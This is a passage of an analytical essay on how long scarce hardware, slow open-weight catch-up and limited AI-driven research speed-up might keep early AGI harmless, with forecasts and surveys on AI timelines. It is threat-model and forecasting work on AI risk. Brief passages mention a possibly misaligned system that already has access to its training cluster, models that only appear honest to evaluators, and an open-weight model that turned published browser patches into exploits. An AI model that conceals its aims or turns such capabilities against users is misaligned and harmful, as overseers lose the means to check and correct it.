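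Much of this hardware is outside the leading laboratories. OpenAI has computing power equal to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, but Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power is probably used for work other than frontier AI. Someone who stole an early AGI, or downloaded an equivalent, might therefore be able to rent the chips to run it.

### Huawei's largest site and the American lead

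China is a real example of AI development with scarce hardware. Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China, including the chips that China makes itself. Huawei runs one of China's largest AI data centres, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which has only 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

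Horinger is growing quickly from this low base. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates from satellite images and company disclosures that the site's computing power rose from the equivalent of 19,000 H100s in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026. The world's largest site had about 80,000 in August 2024, so Huawei was two years behind by this measure. Epoch expects Horinger to reach 141,000 in early 2028. It also reports that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace continued, Horinger's computing power as a share of the record would fall to about 3 percent by early 2028.

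Critics and supporters of the hardware-bound argument have long disagreed about the human brain's computing power, which critics put at about 10^17 operations a second and supporters at about 10^19. Horinger can do 1.6 × 10^20 of the low-precision operations that AI uses each second. On the critics' estimate, it could match 1,600 brains, at a building cost of about $4 million each. On the supporters' estimate, it could match 16, at about $400 million each. An AI needn't work like a brain, so we can't predict from either estimate what an early AGI will require. But if it needed as much computing power as a brain, the owner of Colossus 2, the largest site, could run about 230 copies even on the supporters' estimate.

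Huawei will probably remain short of chips for some years because it lacks high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in computing per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia a lead in total computing power of roughly 200-fold in 2026 and 100-fold in 2028. Huawei's main hope of closing the per-chip gap is a design that stacks circuits vertically, and the first AI chip to use it won't arrive until 2030.

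The American government could end part of this shortage much sooner by reversing its limits on chip exports to China. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give the country more AI computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

### What happens to the price

Another objection to relying on scarce hardware uses a thought experiment in which someone publishes a program that would try to destroy humanity if run. At first only a few large companies have enough hardware, and they are careful enough to leave it alone or run it only in a sandbox. But the amount of hardware it needs falls each year until somebody careless can run it. Critics conclude that it is useless for careful people to have the biggest computer first. That goes too far, because careful people could use the intervening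 years to prepare defences, though they would need to know roughly how many years they had.

An AI capability becomes cheaper to run as chips get cheaper and as researchers learn to get the same ability from smaller and more efficient models. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, from September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a capability that costs $10 million a year to run would cost about $770,000 after one year, $59,000 after two and $4,600 after three.

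Other measurements give very different rates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates by Erol and colleagues that the cost of solving problems fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems, but by a factor of only 3.23 a year on AIME 2024, a harder mathematics competition. The table applies these rates to the same $10 million system.

| Basis of the estimate | Yearly fall | After one year | After two years | After three years | Time to reach $10,000 |
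|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better chips alone, doubling every 18 months | 1.6-fold | $6.3 million | $4.0 million | $2.5 million | 15 years |
| AIME 2024 | 3.23-fold | $3.1 million | $960,000 | $300,000 | 5.9 years |
| Epoch AI's overall estimate | 13-fold | $770,000 | $59,000 | $4,600 | 2.7 years |
| MATH 500 | 24.5-fold | $410,000 | $17,000 | $680 | 2.2 years |

The hardware-bound argument in effect uses the first row, where the system's cost would take 15 years to fall to $10,000 a year. In the other rows, it would take between two and six years. Even these rows don't cover the full range, since Epoch AI has found rates from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance.

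There are good reasons to doubt that an early AGI would become cheaper at the 13-fold rate. A developer can train a small model to do well on a particular kind of test, and its score may then be a poor guide to its other abilities. An AGI has to be good at nearly everything, including long tasks where small errors accumulate, so its price might fall at a rate closer to the one for the harder benchmark. Some savings also run out, because a company can halve the precision of a model's arithmetic only a few times before the answers get worse.

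Prices also depend on demand. If a copy of an early AGI could do work worth $200,000 a year on chips that rent for $20,000, companies would bid up the rent, and the system might stay expensive even as it became much more efficient. High rents would price out hobbyists, but not a government or a criminal group that expected to gain more than it paid. But early AGI could find ways to make its successors cheaper, in which case costs would fall faster than the past rate suggests.

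The yearly price also makes the barrier look higher than it is. A system that costs $10 million a year costs about $27,000 a day, and some kinds of harm take only a few days' work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a case from October 2026 in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, studied security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. It turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

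### How quickly open-weight models catch up

A low running cost helps outsiders only if they can obtain the system. They could steal its weights, but they may only have to wait for another company to publish a model that is about as good. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its Epoch Capabilities Index. For example, Kimi K2.6, released in April by the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 152, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi K2.6, scored 158.

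Open models appear to lag further behind on tests that developers cannot see in advance. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. If some developers of open models tune them to public tests, the private figure is probably the better guide to the lag on an ability as broad as AGI.

Several groups have measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cybersecurity, where an early system could do serious harm. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the lag at six to seven months. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 trailed the closed models by four months on narrow tasks and by seven on longer simulated attacks. Its earlier measurements had shown a gap of six to ten months. CAISI, which tests AI for the American government, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably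 the most capable open-weight model in this field, but judged it significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. The two findings are compatible because closed models had made unusually large gains in April, two months before GLM-5.2 came out, so a lag of a few months could still mean a large difference in capability.

Chinese companies make many of the leading open-weight models, so a shortage of chips has not kept them far behind in capability. Their models trail American ones by months, although their largest computing sites are about two years behind. Part of the reason may be that matching an earlier model can take much less computing power. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored slightly higher than Grok 4, which the American company xAI had released six months earlier, and used an estimated one eighty-sixth or so of the computing power for training.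 Epoch labels the figure for Grok 4 speculative, and xAI may have used far more than it needed. Still, a follower with much less hardware can reach a given level soon after the leader, although it can run fewer copies.

The lag for models that run on home equipment is only slightly longer. Epoch AI found in 2025 that open models small enough for a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. It concluded that frontier capabilities would probably become widely available, without restrictions, within a year. That is much sooner than the 13-fold rate suggests for a $10 million system, perhaps because the comparison relies on benchmark scores. A home computer that matches an early AGI on a set of questions might still fail at a month-long project. It also runs only one copy at a useful speed, whereas a data centre can run thousands.

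Governments could try to lengthen the lag by restricting what companies publish. The United States has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models, but it doesn't cover open ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Even an American rule that covered open models would not bind the Chinese companies that publish many of the strongest ones.

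### How long scarce hardware keeps early systems harmless

Scarce hardware gives almost no protection against the company that built the system, or against the system itself if it is misaligned. Both already have access to the training cluster, which can probably run thousands of copies. Whether such a system is harmless therefore depends on its abilities, its aims and the controls around it.

For everyone else, protection lasts until they can both obtain an equivalent system and pay to run it. Suppose a developer finishes an early AGI that costs $10 million a year to run, and another company publishes an equally capable model seven months later. If the price falls 13-fold a year, running that model would then cost about $2.2 million a year, or $43,000 a week. Few individuals could pay that, but a criminal group could afford a week of use. If publication takes ten months and the price falls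 only 3.23-fold a year, a week would cost about $72,000, which such a group could probably still afford. For harm that needs one copy for a short time, such as breaking into a hospital's computers, hardware would therefore support the harmlessness claim for somewhat less than a year.

Limited access to hardware would protect for longer against harm that needs many copies running at once. Ten thousand copies of the same system would cost $100 billion a year at first. After three years they would cost $46 million a year if costs fell 13-fold annually, or about $3 billion if they fell 3.23-fold. A small group could not run that many copies in the first year, and perhaps not for several more, although a large state or technology company could do so much earlier.

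A company that needs five years for its safety work, as in the earlier example, could not rely on scarce hardware to keep outsiders' copies harmless for that long. Limits on chip sales would help most against operations that need thousands of copies. Keeping the weights from being stolen or published would matter more against an attacker who needs one copy for a week.

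## Measurements of how far AI already speeds up AI research

The gap claim also depends on how much early systems speed up the development of their successors, because any speed-up shortens the gap while developers are still learning from the early systems. This effect is already partly measurable in the AI companies use today.

### Programming with and without AI

The best-known experiment found that AI made programmers slower. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 experienced developers complete 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. *Nobody Will Work Without AI Now. Nobody Can Estimate Anything Either*, by Bachel and Malina, reports that the developers were 19 percent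 slower with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them 20 percent faster.

The tools in that trial are long out of date. METR, which ran it, began another in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers, but later judged the data unreliable (METR 2026). Many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. These are probably the developers AI helps most, so the data probably understate the benefit. Bachel and Malina report an estimated speed-up of 18 percent for some of the original developers, with a confidence interval from a 38 percent speed-up to a 9 percent slowdown.

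METR also asked 349 technical workers in early 2026 how much AI increased the value of their work. According to Clawdbytes (2026), the median answer was 1.4- to 2-fold, up from about 1.3-fold a year earlier. If these workers overestimated as much as the developers in the first trial did, the true increase was between zero and 1.4-fold. Workers may have become better judges since that trial, but METR (2026) accepts that it is difficult to tell how much respondents to such surveys overestimate.

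Epoch AI avoided self-reports by studying the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It asked three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each of 7,524 changes without AI. On a small but growing share of days, a contributor produced work that would have taken such an engineer more than 24 hours. This method measures output more directly than self-reports do, but it relies on the models' estimates and doesn't show how much the changes mattered.

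### The length of task that AI can finish

METR also measures how long a task AI can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, in hours of expert human work, that the model should complete half the time. METR estimates this from more than a hundred software tasks.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude Opus 3 could complete four-minute tasks in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks of about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks a year after that. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* estimates that this task length now doubles about every 129 days, with a confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. At that rate, it would grow from 12 hours to a working month of 170 hours in about 16 months, around the middle of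 2027.

METR's tasks are becoming too short to measure the best models. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours, and by October 2026 it had published no horizon for several newer models. Reviewers also rejected as illegitimate at least 16 percent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. A high score on long tasks therefore overstates how much labour AI saves, especially if a person has to check every result.

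### Choosing which experiments to run

Research also requires people to decide which problems to study, which experiments to run and what the results mean. Researchers call this skill research taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the part that concerns experiments, using eight open-ended AI research problems, such as selecting training data for a language model.

The model under test describes an experiment to a separate coding agent, which writes the code, runs it on one H100 chip and reports the results. The model then chooses the next experiment, and continues until it has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours overall. Every run uses the same coding agent, so better programming cannot explain why one model does better than another.

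Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent and limits. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the standard. If the expert needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a score and a model needs 10, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 each on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, including salary.

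The efficiency of the best models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 (confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0 months), compared with every 14 months before then. Their final scores relative to the experts, regardless of how much chip time they used, have doubled every 14.6 months throughout. New models reach a good result much sooner than their predecessors did, but the best result they can reach is still improving at the old rate. The faster trend matters more if AI advances through many ordinary improvements, and the slower one matters more if it depends on a few difficult discoveries.

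Jaffe and Sherburn looked for such discoveries by having an AI model classify 540 final submissions. Most of the stronger ones combined published methods, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. The human experts' submissions contained none either, so 40 hours of chip time may be too little to expect an invention.

Unlike most research, each problem also comes with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of two models fell by about half. The drop was not statistically significant, and the experts the models were compared with could see their scores. Still, the drop is in the expected direction, since researchers at the frontier often have to invent their own measures of progress.

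TasteVal leaves out the choice of problem, and evidence on broader judgement is less favourable to AI. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) asked six models to propose experiments based on seven recent papers and to rank them. A separate program attempted all 415 proposals, and AI auditors judged 194 to be sound, valuable and new. The models' top-ranked proposals matched the auditors' favourites more often than chance, but Kanke could not show that they were better than the proposals each model had written first. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judgement of AI safety proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60 percent of pairs of proposals, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent agreement among humans.

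TasteVal still strengthens the case for a short gap, because it measures how much better AI improves the choice of experiments, an effect that Cunningham and colleagues left out of their growth model. On their central figures, AI's effect on research productivity was still too weak for self-sustaining progress. Jaffe and Sherburn find that experiments become about 15 percent more efficient for each point that the AI choosing them gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If AI directed every experiment and no money went to human researchers, adding this effect to the one in the growth model would make progress self-sustaining for most of the values that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of research spending still went to people, this would hold only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30 percent of spending. Jaffe and Sherburn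 call these calculations naive extrapolations, because the calculations assume that a trend measured on single chips also holds for the huge experiments of a frontier laboratory.

### What the laboratories report about themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published internal figures on their own research (OpenAI's are in *Research acceleration*, 2026). Some are counts or test results, while others depend on the opinions of staff or an AI judge.

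| Company | Quantity | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of merged code written by Claude, May 2026 | Over 80% | Count |
| Anthropic | Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 8-fold | Count |
| Anthropic | Speed-up of a program that trains a small model | About 3-fold in May 2025, 52-fold in April 2026 | Test |
| Anthropic | How often Claude suggested a better next step than a researcher had taken | 64% of 129 cases | AI judge |
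| Anthropic | Output with Mythos Preview, compared with no AI | 4-fold | Median estimate of 130 staff |
| OpenAI | Agent working time per day of human work, August 2026 | 3.1 eight-hour days | Count |
| OpenAI | Successful tasks of four to eight hours that needed human intervention | Over half | AI classifier |

The counts are the most reliable figures, but they measure only activity. Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The 52-fold speed-up depends on how inefficient the original program was, although a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the same program four times faster. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 days measures how long agents run, not whether their work was worth doing.

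The 64 percent figure covers only moments that Anthropic chose because a researcher had taken a wrong turn. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the AI judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. The comparison between models is more useful. Five months earlier, the best model had won only 51 percent of the wrong-turn cases.

Staff estimates deserve less weight. Anthropic itself expects the true gain in March was somewhat less than fourfold. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report and concluded that a staff survey in the report provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and how it framed its questions.

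OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, and very little of what the agents write is high-level planning. Pachocki strongly expects that the speed of recent progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. He bases this on internal results but gives no figures, so outsiders can treat it only as an informed opinion.

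### Why progress speeds up less than tasks do

OpenAI doesn't expect overall progress to keep pace with its own figures. If AI speeds up only part of a project, the rest soon takes most of the time. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80 days of the work ten times faster but leaves the other 20 unchanged. The project now takes 8 + 20 = 28 days, so it goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days and go only five times faster. In general, if AI makes a share *p* of the work *k* times faster, the overall speed-up is

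1 ÷ (1 − p + p/k)

Under Amdahl's law, the steps that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole process can get. Anthropic already faces this limit, because its engineers now produce code faster than people can review it. But the slow steps can be sped up too. Anthropic has given some of the reviewing to Claude, and estimates that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

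A shortage of chips for experiments is harder to fix, and OpenAI's experience in August suggests that its researchers face one. After OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure computers, the chips allocated to Astra-class work fell by 59 percent in a week. Researchers quickly used more chips for work on other models, which offset about 85 percent of the decline. They would have been less likely to do so if they had lacked experiments to run.

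### How fast one company is improving its models

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measures how quickly Anthropic's models improve, which avoids the need to add up the effects of separate tasks. METR staff spent 11 weeks with the company, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data, including scores for unreleased models.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR includes models from all developers, the estimate falls to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. METR applies its conclusion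 only to well-specified tasks, and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so readers have to trust METR's judgement for much of the conclusion. The company had been more cautious in public. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in August that AI had not yet sped up its research "by a factor of 2", although METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same report.

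The cause of the acceleration is more uncertain than its size. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration in April 2024, when the best scores on its index began to rise almost twice as fast, at about the time developers began to build reasoning models. This is a reason for caution, because a new training method can evidently nearly double the pace without AI doing much of the research.

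Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much faster researchers would have to work for AI to double overall progress. Because larger training runs also increase capability, doubling overall progress would require software to improve two to three times as fast. Software improvements depend on both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the hardware for experiments grows no faster than before, the labour speedup must be the square of the software speedup, or four- to ninefold. Easy improvements also run out sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate to about tenfold. Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about twelvefold, but given the record of self-reports, this only weakly supports the estimate.

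Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the assumption about hardware. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments, and this is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

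If AI makes labour four times as productive and nothing else changes, software improves about 2.1 times as fast. If the company also gives its researchers four times as many chips, software improves four times as fast. Tadepalli estimates that AI then accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration. The gap shrinks either way, but if Tadepalli is right, governments could lengthen it by limiting the chips that companies use for research.

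So far, AI mostly helps human researchers. Globaia reports that METR found AI cannot yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. A speed-up of this size has therefore appeared before AI can do all of the research itself. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

The company in the earlier example had five and a half years to do five years of safety work. If it had based the five and a half years on the pace of progress before October 2025, a 1.1-fold acceleration would leave it exactly five years. It would have 3.9 years at 1.4-fold and 2.9 years at 1.9-fold, so only the lowest of METR's estimates would give it enough time.

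Safety work could still finish if AI sped it up as much as everything else. In an encouraging example from Anthropic, researchers tested whether a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. Two people took about a week to close 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. A team of Claude agents closed 97 percent with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

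Much alignment work has no such score, because researchers cannot easily tell whether a model is honest or has only learned to appear so. Pachocki notes that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones. AI will therefore probably speed up capability research more than alignment research, unless developers find better ways to check alignment or put more of their AI labour into alignment research.

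## Forecasts and surveys on whether progress will stall

AI sped up AI research in 2026, but the length of the gap depends on whether it keeps doing so. Some researchers who accept the measurements still expect progress to slow, either before anyone builds an early AGI or soon afterwards.

### The case for a stall

Investment in AI cannot keep growing at its recent rate forever, and a modest slowdown could add decades to timelines. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Ege Erdil starts from the about $20 trillion a year that people worldwide earn for work they can do remotely. Erdil, who has since moved from Epoch AI to Google DeepMind, treats this as the revenue the industry would need to automate all such work. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at its previous rate, it would reach that figure in seven or eight years.

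Erdil expects it to take longer. The revenue of internet companies doubled every year on average during the 1990s, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000. Nvidia's growth had also changed by 2025, when the company was adding about $20 billion of annual revenue each quarter. At that rate, it would need some 250 years to reach $20 trillion. Erdil considers that too pessimistic and prefers a curve on which the growth rate falls by about 30 percent with each doubling, so that each doubling takes 1.43 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, seven doublings take 26 years on this curve, compared with seven years without a slowdown.

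The skills that AI still lacks may also need far more computing power. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about 1,000 times faster at translation, but Erdil puts their advantage at less than tenfold on tasks that require acting over many steps. He expects this advantage to shrink further as AI takes on work for which evolution adapted the brain, and concludes that AI will at first need at least as much computing power as the workers it replaces. If a brain does 10^15 operations a second, the world could probably afford enough chips in about 20 years, but the brain's speed is very uncertain. At 10^17 operations a second, the lower of the two estimates in the dispute over hardware-bound AI, the same chips would match only about an eighth of humanity.

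Other skills are hard to train because practice is slow or dangerous. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of self-driving cars. AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved by repeatedly driving and collecting data, but this took over two decades because it wasn't safe to put large numbers of them on public roads while they still drove badly. Much office work has a similar problem, since organisations never write down a lot of what their staff know.

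Narayanan and Kapoor add that the economy takes decades to absorb a new technology. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened the first central generating station, electricity had not visibly raised productivity. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

These points are strongest in combination. Developers need revenue to pay for the next generation of chips, and that revenue depends on customers who may take decades to reorganise. If investors lose patience before then, slow adoption could slow progress in AI itself. This claim is stronger than that of Narayanan and Kapoor, who accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing and say their argument about slow economic effects would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast.

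### What the sceptics say now

Erdil's timelines have shortened. In 2025, his median for automating remote work alone was about 2045. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a podcast discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, his median for full automation is 2040. He also now thinks an explosion in AI progress from software alone is more likely. In 2025, he gave about a 10 percent chance that algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months in the next decade while the stock of chips barely grew. He now gives a software-only explosion a 10 to 20 percent chance within three years.

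Narayanan and Kapoor never based their view on AI progress stalling. When many people found OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that anyone persuaded by that disappointment might have misunderstood them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but see a growing gap between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. When they had frontier AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

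In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) adds that the framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern, and he doubts that automating research tasks will do so. Replying to Anthropic's figures on automation, he points out that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code but release products only moderately faster. He expects AI to take over every task that people can specify, while people keep the work between tasks, which is hard to formalise. He also wants people to keep this work because it lets them stay in control, and he thinks regulators should focus on research loops that run without people. The bottleneck this work creates is an uncertain basis for predicting a stall, since a company in a race has good reason to remove it.

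Nathan Lambert, who writes about language models, takes a middle position. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (Lambert, 2026), he expects language models to become superhuman at engineering large clusters of chips within a few years, but doesn't think this will make them very different in kind. In March, in *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026), he had found it hard to imagine language models taking another big step, though he expected them to master some new tasks. Later that year, AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

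### Forecasts without a stall

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, made the sharpest forecast revision of the year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast two milestones. The first is a *superhuman AI researcher*, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. All of them now think this will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development by a lot. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it earliest, gave it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The second milestone is AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, which they give a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028.

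They reach the first date in several ways:

| Method | Date of the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend workers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only runs of the project's older model that match METR's estimate of AI's present effect | February 2027 |

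The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because several depend on data from Anthropic. METR's finding that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as before influenced the forecast more than any other evidence. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic commissioned METR's report and was about to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. METR's estimate may still be right, but Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking it properly.

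Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's report that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Under their most aggressive model in August, the chance of such an effect by November was less than 4 percent. Suppose METR would report this figure 80 percent of the time if the effect were real and 20 percent if it weren't. Someone who started at 4 percent should then raise their estimate only to about 14 percent. A much larger revision makes sense only for someone who already had little trust in the model.

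The group did have reasons for doubt. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had already described "huge weaknesses" in the model's original method, including that nobody knows what task length corresponds to fully automated programming. The group's forecasts had also moved before. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that companies would value above all their human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

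Nextgov/FCW (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* that the forecasting group Sentinel had also moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano gives a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year if there is no slowdown.

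The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortened his forecast within about three months. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. These forecasters read one another's work and rely on much of the same evidence, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent observers would be.

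### How much of the spread comes from definitions

Surveys of larger groups give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a three-year panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting contests. In April and May 2026, its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The table compares the answers with other forecasts, including Erdil's date for rapid economic growth, from a *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, and a survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues review.

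| Who answered, and when | Milestone | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | An intelligence explosion that makes AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
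| Erdil, 2025 | Automation of all remote work | Median about 2045 |
| Erdil, 2025 | American economic growth above 5% a year | Median 2055–2060 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047, if it happens this century |
| AI experts, spring 2026 | The same | Median 2050, if it happens this century |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better than people at every task | Median 2047 |
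| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | Median 2116 |

Definitions affect forecasts. Erdil's 2025 answers differ by 10 to 15 years depending on whether the question is about remote work or economic growth. The AI researchers' two answers differ by 69 years, which is harder to justify. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines could do every task by 2047, they could do every job by then too. Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation also requires companies to deploy the machines, but both survey questions asked what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt. Much of the difference therefore seems to come from how people respond to the wording. Sarma and colleagues report that framing can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

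Wording can also mislead the people who report a survey. In an earlier wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panel members what share of the panel would later describe progress up to 2030 as slow, moderate or rapid. A prediction that 30 percent of the panel will call progress rapid is different from a 30 percent chance that progress will be rapid. According to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected its account of the answers after criticism.

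Definitions explain much less of the current disagreement. The AI Futures Project's second milestone is roughly as demanding as the spring survey's, since it requires AI to beat top experts, not just professionals at the 90th percentile. Yet Lifland and colleagues think it could well arrive before 2028, about 20 years before the panel's medians. The survey came before most of the year's results in mathematics and before METR's report, so the panelists might give earlier dates now. But Erdil and Kokotajlo gave very different probabilities even though they answered the same question on the same day.

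### The causal claims behind the numbers

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines where such disagreements come from. The researchers used several language models to break down the opinions of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises, which they sorted into definitions, present facts, forecasts, causal claims and values. Two people checked the results for 30 speakers. Of 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, 82 percent contradicted each other. The speakers disagreed mainly about forecasts and causal claims, and rarely about present facts.

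Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, considers the danger overstated, while Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. Both consider human extinction unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can do today. LeCun expects gradual development in which people find countermeasures to each new threat, whereas Yampolskiy expects systems that keep improving and a failure from which nobody can recover. They disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people can correct their mistakes, and the gap and learning claims depend on those questions.

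The guests of one podcast don't represent all experts, and the language models had to infer about a third of the causal premises because speakers left them unstated. But the finding fits the debate between Erdil and Kokotajlo, who differ mainly over whether AI can improve its own software explosively on a fixed stock of chips. New evidence could narrow that disagreement, whereas a dispute about values might persist regardless of the evidence.

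### Signs for and against a stall in late 2026

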